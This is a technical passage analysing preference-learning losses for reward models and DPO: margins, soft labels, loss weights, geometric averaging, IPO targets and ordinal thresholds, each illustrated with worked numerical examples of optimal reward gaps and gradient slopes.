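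The margin increases the optimal gap proportionally more when the majority is narrow. At m = 3, the optimal gap for a share of 0.55 is nearly eight times as large as without a margin, while the gap for 0.95 only doubles. In a panel of ten split five to five, changing one vote raises the optimal gap from zero to 2.32 at m = 3, compared with 0.41 without a margin.

With a large margin m, the loss is nearly a straight line between −m and m, with slope 1 − 2p. This is the interpolated hinge loss that Liu and colleagues considered, whose optimum is the same for every p between 0.5 and 1. For large m, the optimal gap is about m + log((2p − 1)/(1 − p)), so it depends more on the margin than on p.

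Margins can also vary between the labels on one pair. In the earlier panel, six annotators find A slightly better and four find B significantly better. With margins of 1 and 3, the slopes balance at a gap of 0.40 in favour of A, almost the same as the 0.41 from counting votes alone. Apple's table of target probabilities gave −0.12, in favour of B. The strong opinions carry less weight under the margin loss than under Apple's table because the slope for one label can never exceed 1 in size and is already 0.5 at Δ = 0 without a margin.

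### Margins that come from a score for each response

Some margins are differences between two fixed scores, m = s(A) − s(B). The loss subtracts m from the reward gap if the label favours A, and s(B) − s(A), which is −m, if it favours B, so the margin favours the same response under either label.

Subtracting this margin from the reward gap gives

Δ − m = [r(A) − s(A)] − [r(B) − s(B)].

The loss is therefore the hard-label loss for a shifted reward, r − s. A fully flexible model will make r − s equal to the reward it would have learned from hard labels, so its reward r will be the hard-label reward plus the score s, and the margin won't change what it learns from the preferences.

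The same algebra gives the optimal gap for a soft label combined with a margin of fixed direction. The loss is

−p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(m − Δ),

its slope is σ(Δ − m) − p, and its optimum is m + logit(p). For p = 0.7, the optimal gap is 1.55 at m = 0.7 and 3.85 at m = 3. These are larger than the 1.22 and 3.29 above, because the labels for B no longer receive a margin of their own. If the score favours B by 1, m is −1 and the optimal gap is −0.15, so the score overrules the vote.

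In DPO, subtracting s(A) − s(B) from the reward gap has the same effect on the loss as replacing π_ref(y) with π_ref(y)·e^(s(y)/β), up to a constant that cancels. By the formula for the best policy, this new reference is the policy that reinforcement learning would reach if it optimised s with the same β. ODPO with such a margin is therefore ordinary DPO with a reference policy already tuned for s. Training still starts from the original model, so the shifted gap begins at −m instead of zero.

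Whether the model can absorb a margin depends on how developers compute it. Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The plain differences give margins of 1, 1 and 2 for the three pairs, and the first two add up to the third. The logarithms of those differences are 0, 0 and 0.69, which don't add up this way, so no set of scores can have them as its differences. Amini and colleagues compared three offsets: the logarithm of the score difference, the plain difference, and the difference between the logarithms of the scores. A flexible model could absorb the last two because each subtracts one response's value from the other's.

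### Using the probability itself as the margin

A developer who has a soft label p might set m = p so that stronger preferences get larger margins. The loss for a pair with A as the recorded winner is then −log σ(Δ − p), and its slope in Δ is −σ(p − Δ).

Published methods use other quantities as the margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) divides existing adaptive margins into those based on scores from human or AI annotators and those based on the outputs of learned reward models. A rating or a score difference can be zero for two equally good responses, while their preference probability is 0.5.

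The table compares this margin with the earlier losses and with two possible fixes, m = 2p − 1 and m = logit(p). The hard-label and margin losses all treat A as the winner.

| Loss | p = 0.5, Δ = 0 | p = 0.7, Δ = 0 | p = 0.95, Δ = 0 | p = 0.7, Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated | 0 | −0.20 | −0.45 | +0.18 |
| Hard label | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.12 |
| Margin m = p | −0.62 | −0.67 | −0.72 | −0.21 |
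| Margin m = 2p − 1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.71 | −0.17 |
| Margin m = logit(p) | −0.50 | −0.70 | −0.95 | −0.24 |

If the margin m equals the preference probability p, the margin loss has a slope of −0.62 at a reward gap of zero for an evenly split pair (p = 0.5). The hard-label loss has a slope of −0.5 there, and the interpolated loss has a slope of zero. For a pair with p = 0.7 and a gap of 2, the interpolated loss narrows the gap, while the margin loss widens it almost twice as fast as the hard-label loss does.

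The probability also makes little difference to training. Raising p from 0.5 to 1 only changes the slope at Δ = 0 from −0.62 to −0.73. After a long run, the gaps of an even pair and a near-unanimous one would differ by at most 0.5, the difference between their margins. Subtracting p is therefore close to subtracting a constant 0.75 from every pair's reward gap.

If the dataset keeps conflicting labels and each winner's own probability is the margin, the loss for the seven-to-three vote subtracts 0.7 for labels that favor A and 0.3 for labels that favor B. The optimal gap is then 1.29. For an even split it is zero, because the opposing labels cancel. The problem with even pairs arises when developers store p and one winner, as datasets with soft labels usually do.

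The first repair, m = 2p − 1, sets the margin to 0 for an even pair and 1 for a unanimous one. This removes the extra push on even pairs, but they still receive the full gradient of a hard label. A margin can encode how much better the winner is, but only a soft label or leaving out the pair can stop the loss from favoring the winner.

The second repair, m = logit(p), measures the margin in log odds, the same unit as the reward gap. The loss then has slope −p at Δ = 0, so this repair distinguishes weak from strong preferences more clearly. The margin becomes infinite at p = 1, so developers would have to cap it. For p = 0.7, the margin equals the interpolated loss's optimal gap of 0.85, but the margin loss still has a slope of −0.5 at that gap.

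Combining this margin with a soft label would count the same information twice. With the margin's direction fixed, the optimal gap would be m + logit(p) = 2 logit(p), or 1.69 for the seven-to-three vote. In DPO, halving β instead would have the same effect on the policy.

### The unit of the margin

The effect of a margin of 0.7 depends on the scale of the reward. It would hardly matter in a reward model whose gaps range from −10 to 10, but it would dominate the loss in one whose gaps stay below 1. Most margins are based on ratings or scores with arbitrary units, so published methods multiply them by a coefficient (α in Amini and colleagues' method). Using the raw probability as the margin sets this coefficient to 1, with no reason to think that value is right.

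In DPO, the effect also depends on β, because a margin of m corresponds to a log-ratio difference of m/β. For m = 0.7, this is 7 nats at β = 0.1 and 70 nats at β = 0.01. With a fixed-direction margin, the odds at the optimum grow by an extra factor of about 1,100 at β = 0.1 and 2.5 × 10³⁰ at β = 0.01. Lowering β without changing m therefore makes the target change in the policy much larger.

The margin's effect also depends on whether the code subtracts it before or after multiplying by β. If the code subtracts 0.7 from the log-ratio difference before multiplying by β = 0.1, the margin on Δ is only 0.07. The slope at the start of training is then −0.52, close to the −0.5 of ordinary DPO.

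### The margin already present in DPO

DPO has a margin of its own if one looks at the policy's log odds instead of the implicit reward. Let d = log π(A) − log π(B) for the policy in training, and let d_ref be the same quantity for the reference model. The DPO loss is

−log σ(βd − βd_ref).

The term βd_ref is a margin on βd. It is positive when the reference model already favours A and negative when it favours B.

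Cho's *Continued musing on DPO* examines this margin with a hinge loss, which is zero once d exceeds d_ref. To reach zero loss, the new policy must prefer A at least as strongly as the reference model does when the reference ranks the pair correctly, but it can still favour B when the reference ranks the pair wrongly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show formally that, as β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, d_ref − d), a hinge loss whose target, d_ref, can be negative.

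The hinge loss poorly predicts how DPO behaves at common values of β. The smooth DPO loss bends over about 1/β nats, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. If the reference model favours B by 10 nats, or 22,000 to 1, a policy that has moved 8.5 nats towards A has zero hinge loss but still has a DPO slope of −0.3. With hard labels for A, DPO continues to widen the gap and could eventually make the policy favour A.

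Cho also argues that a policy which starts as a copy of the reference model would learn very little, because its hinge loss is already zero. This does not apply to ordinary DPO, where every pair starts with a slope of −0.5. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that the gradient is small when the reference model strongly favours B, but their formula depends on d − d_ref, which is zero for every pair at the start.

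The argument is stronger for a version of DPO in which the reference term has its own coefficient, γ, so that the loss is −log σ(βd − γd_ref). Cho prefers this form because it separates the reference model's ranking from how extreme its probabilities are. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the slope at the start of training is −0.27 for a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly by 10 nats and −0.73 for one that it ranks correctly by 10 nats. With γ = 0, the two slopes swap. SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, drops the reference term in this way and subtracts a constant margin instead. It also divides each log-probability by the length of the response.

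The best RLHF policy, like a DPO policy, can keep favouring B when the reward gap is too small to overcome the reference model's bias. The practical complaint therefore applies to both methods, although Yang and colleagues present the negative margin as a failure of DPO's equivalence with RLHF.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimization, adds a further margin that depends on the reference model:

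m = γ [1/π_ref(A) + 1/π_ref(B)].

The margin is larger for pairs to which the reference model assigns low probability. The reciprocals of whole-response probabilities are enormous. A response of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of e^(−200), and its reciprocal is about 10⁸⁷. If both responses in another pair had log-probabilities 10 nats lower, their margin would be 22,000 times as large. The formula would need rescaling to give usable margins for long responses.

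A second version avoids the reciprocals. It sets a minimum g for the policy's log odds and uses the margin

m = (β/τ) log(1 + e^(τ(g − d_ref))),

where τ controls how smoothly the margin falls to zero. With β = 0.1, g = 1 and τ = 1, a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly by 10 nats gets a margin of 1.1, and one that it ranks correctly by 10 nats gets almost none. The combined margin on the policy's log odds, d_ref + m/β, is always at least g. Since a margin is not a target, this strengthens the push towards the right ranking but does not by itself guarantee it for a pair with conflicting labels.

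### Comparing one preference with another

Annotators can find it hard to put a number on the strength of a preference. Two people may agree on the better response but use a rating scale differently. Chittepu and colleagues instead ask which of two preferences is stronger. If the difference between A and B is greater than the difference between C and D, the gap for the second pair becomes the margin for the first:

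L = −log σ(Δ(A,B) − Δ(C,D)).

The two pairs can come from different prompts. Comparing them could separate the strength of a preference from the level of agreement about it, which vote counts cannot do. In the earlier example, more people noticed the spelling mistake than the dangerous medical error, but an expert shown both pairs could say that the preference against the medical error is stronger.

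The training code treats Δ(C,D), the weaker pair's gap, as a constant when it computes the gradient. Suppose the stronger pair has a gap of 1 and the weaker pair a gap of 2. The slope of the loss with respect to the stronger pair's gap is −0.73, so training widens that gap. If Δ(C,D) were not held constant, the slope with respect to the weaker pair's gap would be +0.73, and training could lower the loss by shrinking or reversing a correct preference.

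DPO-PoP, the DPO version of the method, also limits the margin to between 0 and a chosen maximum, because unlimited margins made the loss fluctuate and could make it explode. It computes the margin from a slowly updated average of the policy's past parameters so that the margin does not change abruptly between steps.

This margin is already in the model's own reward units, so it needs no coefficient to convert ratings into log odds, although the chosen maximum brings back some dependence on scale. The gap for a stronger pair still has no finite optimum, since the slope of the loss is −0.5 when that gap equals the weaker pair's gap.

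The way developers choose comparisons affects which preference pairs the model learns from, because only the stronger pair in each comparison receives a direct gradient. With random comparisons, a pair stronger than 90 per cent of the others receives one about nine times as often as a pair stronger than only 10 per cent. Chittepu and colleagues also test a scheme that compares every pair with the same number of weaker ones, so that each receives a direct gradient equally often. By default, they use twice as many comparisons as there are pairs, rather than comparing every pair with every other.

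### Margins computed from the model's own gap

Other methods calculate the margin from the reward gap the model has already learned, so they need no strength labels. Two such methods from 2025 are based on opposite interpretations of a small gap.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat a small reward gap as a sign that the label may be unreliable in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. Their method, γ-PO, raises the margin for pairs with large gaps and lowers it for pairs with small ones. It chooses the margins by minimising the margin loss plus τ times a KL divergence that keeps the margins from becoming too unequal.

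The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is σ(m − Δ), so lowering the margin reduces the loss most on pairs with small gaps. Suppose two pairs have gaps of 0 and 3, and their margins must sum to 2. Minimising their summed loss plus the KL term gives margins of 0.57 and 1.43 at τ = 1, and 0.97 and 1.03 at τ = 20. A very large τ gives every pair the same margin, as in SimPO.

Lowering the margin protects against some wrong labels more than others. If the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one, with a gap of −3, cutting the margin from 1 to 0.5 changes the slope only from −0.98 to −0.97, so a reversed label affects training almost as much as before. Lowering the margin has more effect when the gap is close to the margin, where the slope changes fastest.

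Sun and colleagues describe γ-PO as a form of label smoothing that smooths ambiguous pairs more. To support this, they find the smoothing rate ε that would give the same loss value as the adjusted margin. For a pair with a gap of 0.5, a baseline margin of 1 and an adjusted margin of 0.95, their formula gives an ε of about −0.04, and a negative rate is the opposite of smoothing. Raising a margin and smoothing a label both increase the loss on a correctly ranked pair, but raising the margin makes the slope steeper, while smoothing makes it shallower. Lower margins weaken the training signal from ambiguous pairs, as smoothing does, but they never narrow a gap that has grown too large.

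Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, treat a small gap as a failure to distinguish the responses. Their reward-model loss therefore gives larger margins to pairs with similar text and small predicted gaps. For each winner i and loser j in a training batch, including losers from other pairs, they compute a cost:

C(i,j) = γ S(i,j) + (1 − γ)[1 − σ(r(i) − r(j))].

Here S is the cosine similarity between the network's internal representations of the two texts, and γ sets the balance between similarity and the predicted gap. With γ = 0.5, a pair with S = 0.9 and a gap of 0 has a cost of 0.70, while a pair with S = 0.3 and a gap of 3 has a cost of 0.17.

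The method then uses optimal transport, which matches one collection of weights with another at the lowest total cost. Here it matches the winners in the batch with the losers. Each can be split among several partners, and an added term favours spreading the matches out. A winner's margin is the total cost of its matches, so it can depend on losers from other prompts, and adding another pair to the batch can change it.

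The published equations leave the size of this margin unclear. They give each winner a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of pairs being matched, and no cost can exceed 1. In a batch of 64 pairs, the margin would then be at most 1/64, or about 0.016, which would change the slope at Δ = 0 only from −0.500 to −0.504. If the implementation rescales each winner's weight to 1, the margin could be as large as 1.

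When people are evenly split on a pair, γ-PO would give it a small margin once the model has learned a small gap, while Li and colleagues would give it a large one. The larger margin would be useful if one response contained a subtle factual error that every expert would recognise, but harmful if the responses were two equally good poems. The model's gap could be small in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

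### Adding a scale for each prompt

The methods so far assume that judgements are equally noisy on every prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) combines a margin based on the annotator's rating with a scale q for each prompt. A larger q means noisier judgements, as with the noise spread in the example of the spelling mistake and the medical error. Without a margin, the optimal reward gap is q·logit(p).

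The margin m can go in two places. The "advantage-only" version applies the sigmoid to Δ/q − m, so the margin is in units of noise and the gap reaches it at Δ = qm. The "whole-residual" version applies the sigmoid to (Δ − m)/q, so the margin is in units of reward and the gap reaches it at Δ = m for any q.

The table gives the optimal gaps for the seven-to-three vote when m = 1 and the margin goes to whichever response wins.

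| Scale q | Gap needed to pass the margin, advantage-only | Whole-residual | Optimal gap for p = 0.7, advantage-only | Whole-residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.86 | 2.18 |

Doubling q doubles the optimal gap in the advantage-only version but changes it less in the whole-residual version, because the margin there stays fixed. Both versions learn more slowly from noisy prompts at first. At Δ = 0, raising q from 0.5 to 2 reduces the size of the slope from 1.46 to 0.37 in the advantage-only version and from 1.76 to 0.31 in the whole-residual version.

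Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in the whole-residual version, even exact values of (Δ − m)/q cannot determine both the rewards and the scale q if the margins are differences of per-response scores. A single pair always meets this condition, because any margin can be written as the difference between two scores. With three responses, the margins may not meet it. Suppose A beats B by a margin of 1 and B beats C by a margin of 1. If the margin between A and C is 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit all three margins. If it is 3, no scores fit, and this inconsistency makes it possible to recover q.

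Most prompts in the training data have only one pair of responses, so the method estimates q by pooling information across prompts. It splits the prompts into five groups and trains five preliminary policies, each on four of the groups. Each policy supplies the reward gaps for the group it was not trained on. A small network learns to predict q from the prompt, and its output stays fixed while the final policy trains.

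The network lowers its loss by giving a prompt a large q when the preliminary gap is below the margin, and a small q when the gap is above it. For a single pair with no restrictions, q would go to infinity or zero. The method avoids this by penalising values far from 1, limiting q to between 0.5 and 2, and keeping its geometric mean at 1.

A large q may therefore reflect noisy annotators, a difficult prompt or a poor preliminary policy, and Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that it recovers the true noise level. Response length can also affect q, because log-ratios add up over tokens. An extended version of the method, ULNM-DPO, divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, both when fitting q and when training the final policy. This changes the gap from reward per response to reward per token, so β also needs a new value.

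The limits on q also restrict how much it can correct. The noise in people's judgements differed by a factor of 50 between the spelling mistake and the medical error, but the largest allowed q is only four times the smallest. All pairs from one prompt share the same q, so it cannot correct for the difference between an obvious flaw in one response and a hidden flaw in another.

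## Weighting, rescaling, regression and ordered thresholds

Subtracting a margin shifts the loss along the gap axis. Developers can instead multiply the whole loss by preference strength, multiply the gap inside the sigmoid, fit the gap to a target with squared error, or train the model to predict the annotator's rating.

### Multiplying the loss by preference strength

Scaled Bradley-Terry gives each pair a weight w that grows with the strength of the preference:

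L(Δ) = −w log σ(Δ), with slope −w(1 − σ(Δ)).

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference project introduced this loss in 2024. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project used weights of 3, 2 and 1 for its grades of preference.

A positive weight w changes the size of the slope but not its sign, so a pair whose labels all favour A still has no finite optimal gap. With a soft label p, the slope is w(σ(Δ) − p), so the optimal gap is logit(p) for every positive w.

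A weight of 3 has the same effect on the average gradient as three copies of the pair. If gradient descent moves Δ directly from zero, the weighted pair reaches any given gap in a third of the time. After 8.4 units of time, weights of 1, 2 and 3 give gaps of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.1. After 152 units, the gaps are 5.0, 5.7 and 6.1. The difference between the gaps for weights 3 and 1 settles near log 3 ≈ 1.10, so late in training a weight of w acts like a margin of log w. Weights and margins differ on a badly misranked pair, because the slope of the loss approaches −3 with a weight of 3 and −1 with a margin of log 3.

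Weights move the optimum when labels conflict. In the earlier panel, six annotators find A slightly better and four find B significantly better. Weights of 1 for "slightly" and 3 for "significantly" give totals of 6 for A and 12 for B, so the optimal gap is log(6/12) = −0.69, in favour of B. Counting votes gave a gap of 0.41, and margins of 1 and 3 gave 0.40, both in favour of A.

Conflicts between pairs work the same way. In the cycle where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, equal weights make all three gaps zero. If the first result has a weight of 3, the gap between A and B rises to 1.28 and the other two fall to −0.64. In a real network, where pairs share parameters, the weights therefore determine which preferences the model fits when it cannot fit them all.

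If w = p, this loss still widens the reward gap for an evenly split pair stored with a single winner. The loss's slope at Δ = 0 is −0.25, half that of a unanimous pair. If w = 2p − 1, the evenly split pair has zero weight and contributes no gradient.

### When "margin" means a weight

Some papers call this weight a margin. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* defines a "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" that multiplies −log σ(Δ) by m instead of subtracting m from the gap. It takes its labels from INF-ORM, a reward model whose developers had GPT-4o rate each preference as 1 (slightly better), 3 (better) or 10 (much better). The paper assigns the same three numbers according to whether the two responses fall in the same, adjacent or opposite quality classes.

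At a gap of 5, multiplying the loss by 10 gives a slope of −0.067, while subtracting 10 from the gap gives a much steeper slope of −0.993. Using Llama 2-style margins as weights would also delete every pair with a value of 0, whereas a margin of 0 leaves the hard-label loss unchanged. It helps to check whether m is inside or outside the logarithm before comparing results or copying settings.

### Weights from a reward model's gap

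Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, proposes a method called MADPO, which sets the weight from a separate reward model. The aim is to learn more from close pairs and less from obvious ones. The developer first trains an ordinary reward model on the preference data and records its gap g for each pair, measured as winner minus loser. A coefficient c then says how much to stretch or shrink that gap:

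c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + [(c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min)] e^(λ(|g| − τ))).

It is above 1 when |g| is below the threshold τ, exactly 1 at τ and below 1 beyond it. The constants c_max and c_min set its limits, and λ sets how sharply it changes. The pair's weight in the DPO loss is

w = σ(c·g)/σ(g) if g > −τ, and w = 1 otherwise.

The slope is −w(1 − σ(Δ)), so a pair with one label again has no finite optimum. The formula makes more sense when both labels occur. If the reward model is exactly right, A wins with probability σ(g), and multiplying this probability by the weight gives σ(c·g). B wins with probability σ(−g), and multiplying by the weight for the signed gap −g gives σ(−c·g). The average loss is therefore the interpolated loss with label σ(c·g), and its optimum is Δ = c·g. Rho proves this for a policy trained with the true reward gaps.

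The table shows the weights for c_max = 4 and τ = 7, which Rho used in one experiment, with c_min = 0.5 and λ = 1 chosen here for illustration.

| Reward model's gap g, winner minus loser | Coefficient c | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3.65 | 1.05 |
| 0.85 | 3.96 | 1.38 |
| 0 | 3.98 | 1 |
| −0.85 | 3.96 | 0.11 |
| −3 | 3.65 | 0.0004 |
| −8 | 0.70 | 1 |

For a true preference of 0.7, the weights raise the optimal gap from 0.85 to 3.35. Most of the change comes from the weights on labels that contradict the reward model. Labels that agree with it have weights between 0.5 and 2, whatever the settings, because σ(g) and σ(c·g) both lie between 0.5 and 1. Labels that moderately contradict it have weights close to zero. With one label per pair, MADPO may therefore work largely by discarding labels that the reward model could not fit.

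The rule for g ≤ −τ caps the weight because it would otherwise grow exponentially as g decreases, reaching 10.8 at g = −8 and about 22,000 at g = −20. In a stress test with 30 per cent of the labels deliberately reversed, Rho found that gradients became unstable without the cap; with the cap, they stayed close to DPO's.

The cap also removes most of the intended restraint on easy pairs. For a true gap of 8, the optimum is log(σ(c·g)/σ(−g)) ≈ 8.0 instead of the 5.6 given by c·g, because labels for the less popular response now have a weight of 1. Δ = c·g holds exactly only when |g| is below τ.

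Rho's ablation is consistent with this analysis. Summaries from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with ordinary DPO had a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 42 to 45 per cent against the base model. Changing only the weights of easy pairs raised this to 48 to 52 per cent, and changing only the weights of close pairs raised it to 80 to 83 per cent. The ablation does not separate the effect of giving agreeing labels more weight from the effect of nearly removing contradicting ones.

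At g = 0, the weight is 1. A pair whose responses get equal scores from the reward model therefore starts with the full DPO slope of −0.5, and only conflicting labels can keep its gap at zero.

### Multiplying the gap by 2p − 1

Geometric DPO (GDPO), the method in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, puts the soft label inside the sigmoid. It replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities. The winner's probability becomes π(A)^p · π(B)^(1−p), and the loser's becomes π(A)^(1−p) · π(B)^p. GDPO does the same for the reference model's probabilities.

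Taking logarithms shows what this does. The difference between the two averages is

[p log π(A) + (1 − p) log π(B)] − [(1 − p) log π(A) + p log π(B)] = (2p − 1)[log π(A) − log π(B)].

The reference terms acquire the same factor, so the DPO gap becomes (2p − 1)Δ and the loss is

L(Δ) = −log σ((2p − 1)Δ).

This derivation treats the constants that would normalise the averages as fixed and ignores them. The slope is

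dL/dΔ = −(2p − 1)(1 − σ((2p − 1)Δ)).

At p = 0.5 the slope is zero at every gap, so equally preferred pairs have no effect on training. The loss is then log 2 ≈ 0.693, although the paper's abstract describes it as approaching zero for equally preferred responses. The interpolated loss instead pulls the gap for these pairs back to zero.

For any p above 0.5, the slope of the GDPO loss is always negative, so no finite gap is optimal. At Δ = 0, however, GDPO and the interpolated loss have the same slope, 0.5 − p. The table compares them at p = 0.7 with a hard-label loss weighted by 2p − 1 = 0.4.

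| Loss, p = 0.7 | Slope at Δ = 0 | Slope at Δ = 2 | Slope at Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated | −0.20 | +0.18 | +0.29 |
| Hard label | −0.50 | −0.12 | −0.007 |
| Hard label, weight 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.003 |
| GDPO | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.048 |

The factor inside the sigmoid delays saturation. At a gap of 5, the input to GDPO's sigmoid is 2, so the weak preference still has a slope seven times as steep as a hard label's. Weaker preferences therefore eventually produce larger gaps than stronger ones. If gradient descent moves Δ directly from zero, the gaps grow as follows.

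| Label p | Gap after 8.4 units of time | Gap after 152 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

After a long run, the model's largest reward gaps would be on pairs about which people were fairly unsure. Short runs avoid this problem, and a small β delays it. At β = 0.1, the 152 units become 15,200 if gradient descent moves log-ratios instead of Δ. GDPO therefore depends on early stopping to keep gaps in proportion to preferences, whereas the interpolated loss gives the right proportions at its optimum.

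GDPO also gives different results depending on how developers store the votes. With ten separate hard labels, seven for A and three for B, GDPO reduces to ordinary DPO and the optimal gap is 0.85. If the same votes are stored as a single row with p = 0.7, the optimal gap is infinite. The interpolated loss gives 0.85 in both cases.

Since 2p − 1 is at most 1, GDPO lowers the average gradient. The paper compensates with a larger β than DPO uses, which restores the gradient on confident pairs but leaves it small on close pairs. GDPO therefore gives a pair less weight the closer it is, whereas MADPO is designed to emphasise close pairs.

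### Squared error and the IPO target

IPO avoids infinite gaps by giving every pair a finite target. Azar and colleagues derive IPO from a general objective that maximises the average of some increasing function of the preference probability, minus the usual KL penalty. If that function is the logit and Bradley-Terry holds, the objective gives the same policy as RLHF and DPO. But the logit heavily rewards small changes near certainty. Raising a preference from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about as much to the objective as raising one from 0.5 to 0.67. IPO uses the probability itself, so the first change adds 0.01 and the second adds 0.17.

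Write h for the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so that Δ = βh. With A as the recorded winner, the IPO loss is

L = (h − 1/(2β))².

The slope of the IPO loss with respect to h is 2(h − 1/(2β)), which is zero at h = 1/(2β), or Δ = 0.5. Asadi and colleagues describe this loss as a squared error between log odds with a fixed soft label of σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. IPO thus trains a unanimous pair to the same gap as cDPO with a constant label of 0.62.

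To include a soft label, weight the two orderings by p and 1 − p. Reversing the pair changes the sign of h:

p(h − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p)(−h − 1/(2β))² = h² − (2p − 1)h/β + 1/(4β²).

Completing the square turns the right-hand side into

(h − (2p − 1)/(2β))² + p(1 − p)/β².

The last term does not depend on the policy, so interpolating IPO gives another squared error, with target h = (2p − 1)/(2β), or Δ = p − 0.5. After multiplying the loss by β², its slope with respect to Δ is 2(Δ − p + 0.5). A pair with p = 0.5 has a target of zero and a slope of 2Δ, so training pushes its gap toward zero more strongly as the gap grows in either direction.

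| Label p | Optimal gap, interpolated | Odds factor at β = 0.1 | Optimal gap, soft-label IPO | Odds factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 7.4 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | about 4,800 | 0.20 | 7.4 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | about 6 × 10¹² | 0.45 | 90 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.50 | 148 |

Part of this difference is only scale. Near p = 0.5, logit(p) is about 4(p − 0.5), so running IPO with a quarter of the β would produce nearly the same policy for close pairs. Measured with the original β, the gaps would then be 0.80 for p = 0.7, 1.8 for p = 0.95 and 2 for p = 1. The methods would still differ on strong preferences, because moving from p = 0.95 to 1 increases the IPO gap by the same amount as any other step of 0.05, while the logit goes to infinity. Without the change in β, an error of 0.01 in p shifts the IPO gap by 0.01 at every p, which makes IPO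 less sensitive to overconfident judges.

The IPO target has a meaning of its own. The best policy for its objective satisfies

h = [P(A beats a random response) − P(B beats a random response)] / β.

If A and B are the only responses and equally common, A beats a random response with probability 0.25 + p/2 and B does so with probability 0.25 + (1 − p)/2. The difference is p − 0.5, the same as the target above. Other responses can change this difference. Suppose people prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time and always prefer both to a third, equally common response C. A then beats a random response with probability 0.733 and B with probability 0.600, so the optimal gap between them is 0.133 instead of 0.20. The pairwise targets are 0.2 for A over B, 0.5 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. They can't all be met, so minimising the squared error gives a compromise between them.

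The units of the gap appear inconsistent in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, which writes the soft-label target as (2p − 1)/(2β) but defines its gap with β already included. Taken literally at β = 0.1, a unanimous pair would need a log-ratio difference of 50 nats instead of 5.

The paper's geometric version of IPO multiplies h by 2p − 1 in the soft-label loss, which gives (2p − 1)²(h − 1/(2β))². The new factor cancels the 2p − 1 in the target, so every pair except those with p = 1/2 has the same optimal gap as under hard-label IPO. The label acts as a weight, affecting only how fast a pair approaches that target.

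### Learning the thresholds between ratings

The losses above require ratings to be converted to numbers. Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, learns this conversion from the data. Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to reward models. They argue that margins, weights and soft-label tables lack any model of how people assign ratings.

Suppose an annotator perceives the reward gap plus random noise from a logistic distribution, and reports the interval in which the result falls. The boundaries are thresholds ζ. The probability that the perceived gap lies below a threshold ζ is σ(ζ − Δ), so the probability of a rating with lower threshold l and upper threshold u is

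P(rating) = σ(u − Δ) − σ(l − Δ).

With a single threshold at zero, the probability of the upper rating is σ(Δ), and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. For seven ratings from "B significantly better" to "A significantly better", it needs six thresholds. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed rating, and its slope simplifies to

dL/dΔ = 1 − σ(u − Δ) − σ(l − Δ).

This is zero when Δ is halfway between l and u. It approaches −1 when the gap is far too small and +1 when it is far too large, so a middle rating bounds the gap on both sides. The next table uses illustrative thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

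| Rating | Interval | Optimal gap | Slope at Δ = 0 | Slope at Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.98 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.44 | +0.96 |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 2.25 | −0.77 | +0.85 |
| A significantly better | above 3 | infinite | −0.95 | −0.12 |

For the highest rating, the upper threshold is infinite and the loss becomes −log σ(Δ − l), the margin loss with a learned margin. For the other ratings, the two losses differ. If ten annotators all found A slightly better, training with the margin loss would widen the gap without limit. With the ordered-threshold loss, the gap settles at 1.0, because "slightly better" is also evidence that the difference is not large.

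When annotators disagree, the optimal gap depends on the strength of their preferences as well as the vote split. If seven annotators find A slightly better and three find B slightly better, the optimal gap is 0.45. If all ten choose "significantly better" with the same split, it is 3.29. The vote split alone would give 0.85 in both cases. If six find A slightly better and four find B significantly better, the optimal gap is −0.51.

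In this model, the optimal gap for an evenly split pair depends on how the dataset records the split. Five votes for each side with mirrored ratings give a gap of zero, as does the rating "about equal". But a dataset that stores only "A slightly better" for the pair would give a training target of 1.0.

### Why the thresholds need regularisation

The loss for a middle rating can be factored into three parts:

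−log σ(Δ − l) − log σ(u − Δ) − log(1 − e^(−(u − l))).

The first two terms keep the gap above l and below u. The third term does not involve the gap and becomes infinite as the thresholds meet, so it keeps them apart. Without the third term, the formula is the immediate-threshold loss. Afsharrad and colleagues leave out this older method because it had performed worse in earlier work. For fixed thresholds, the two losses have identical gradients with respect to the rewards.

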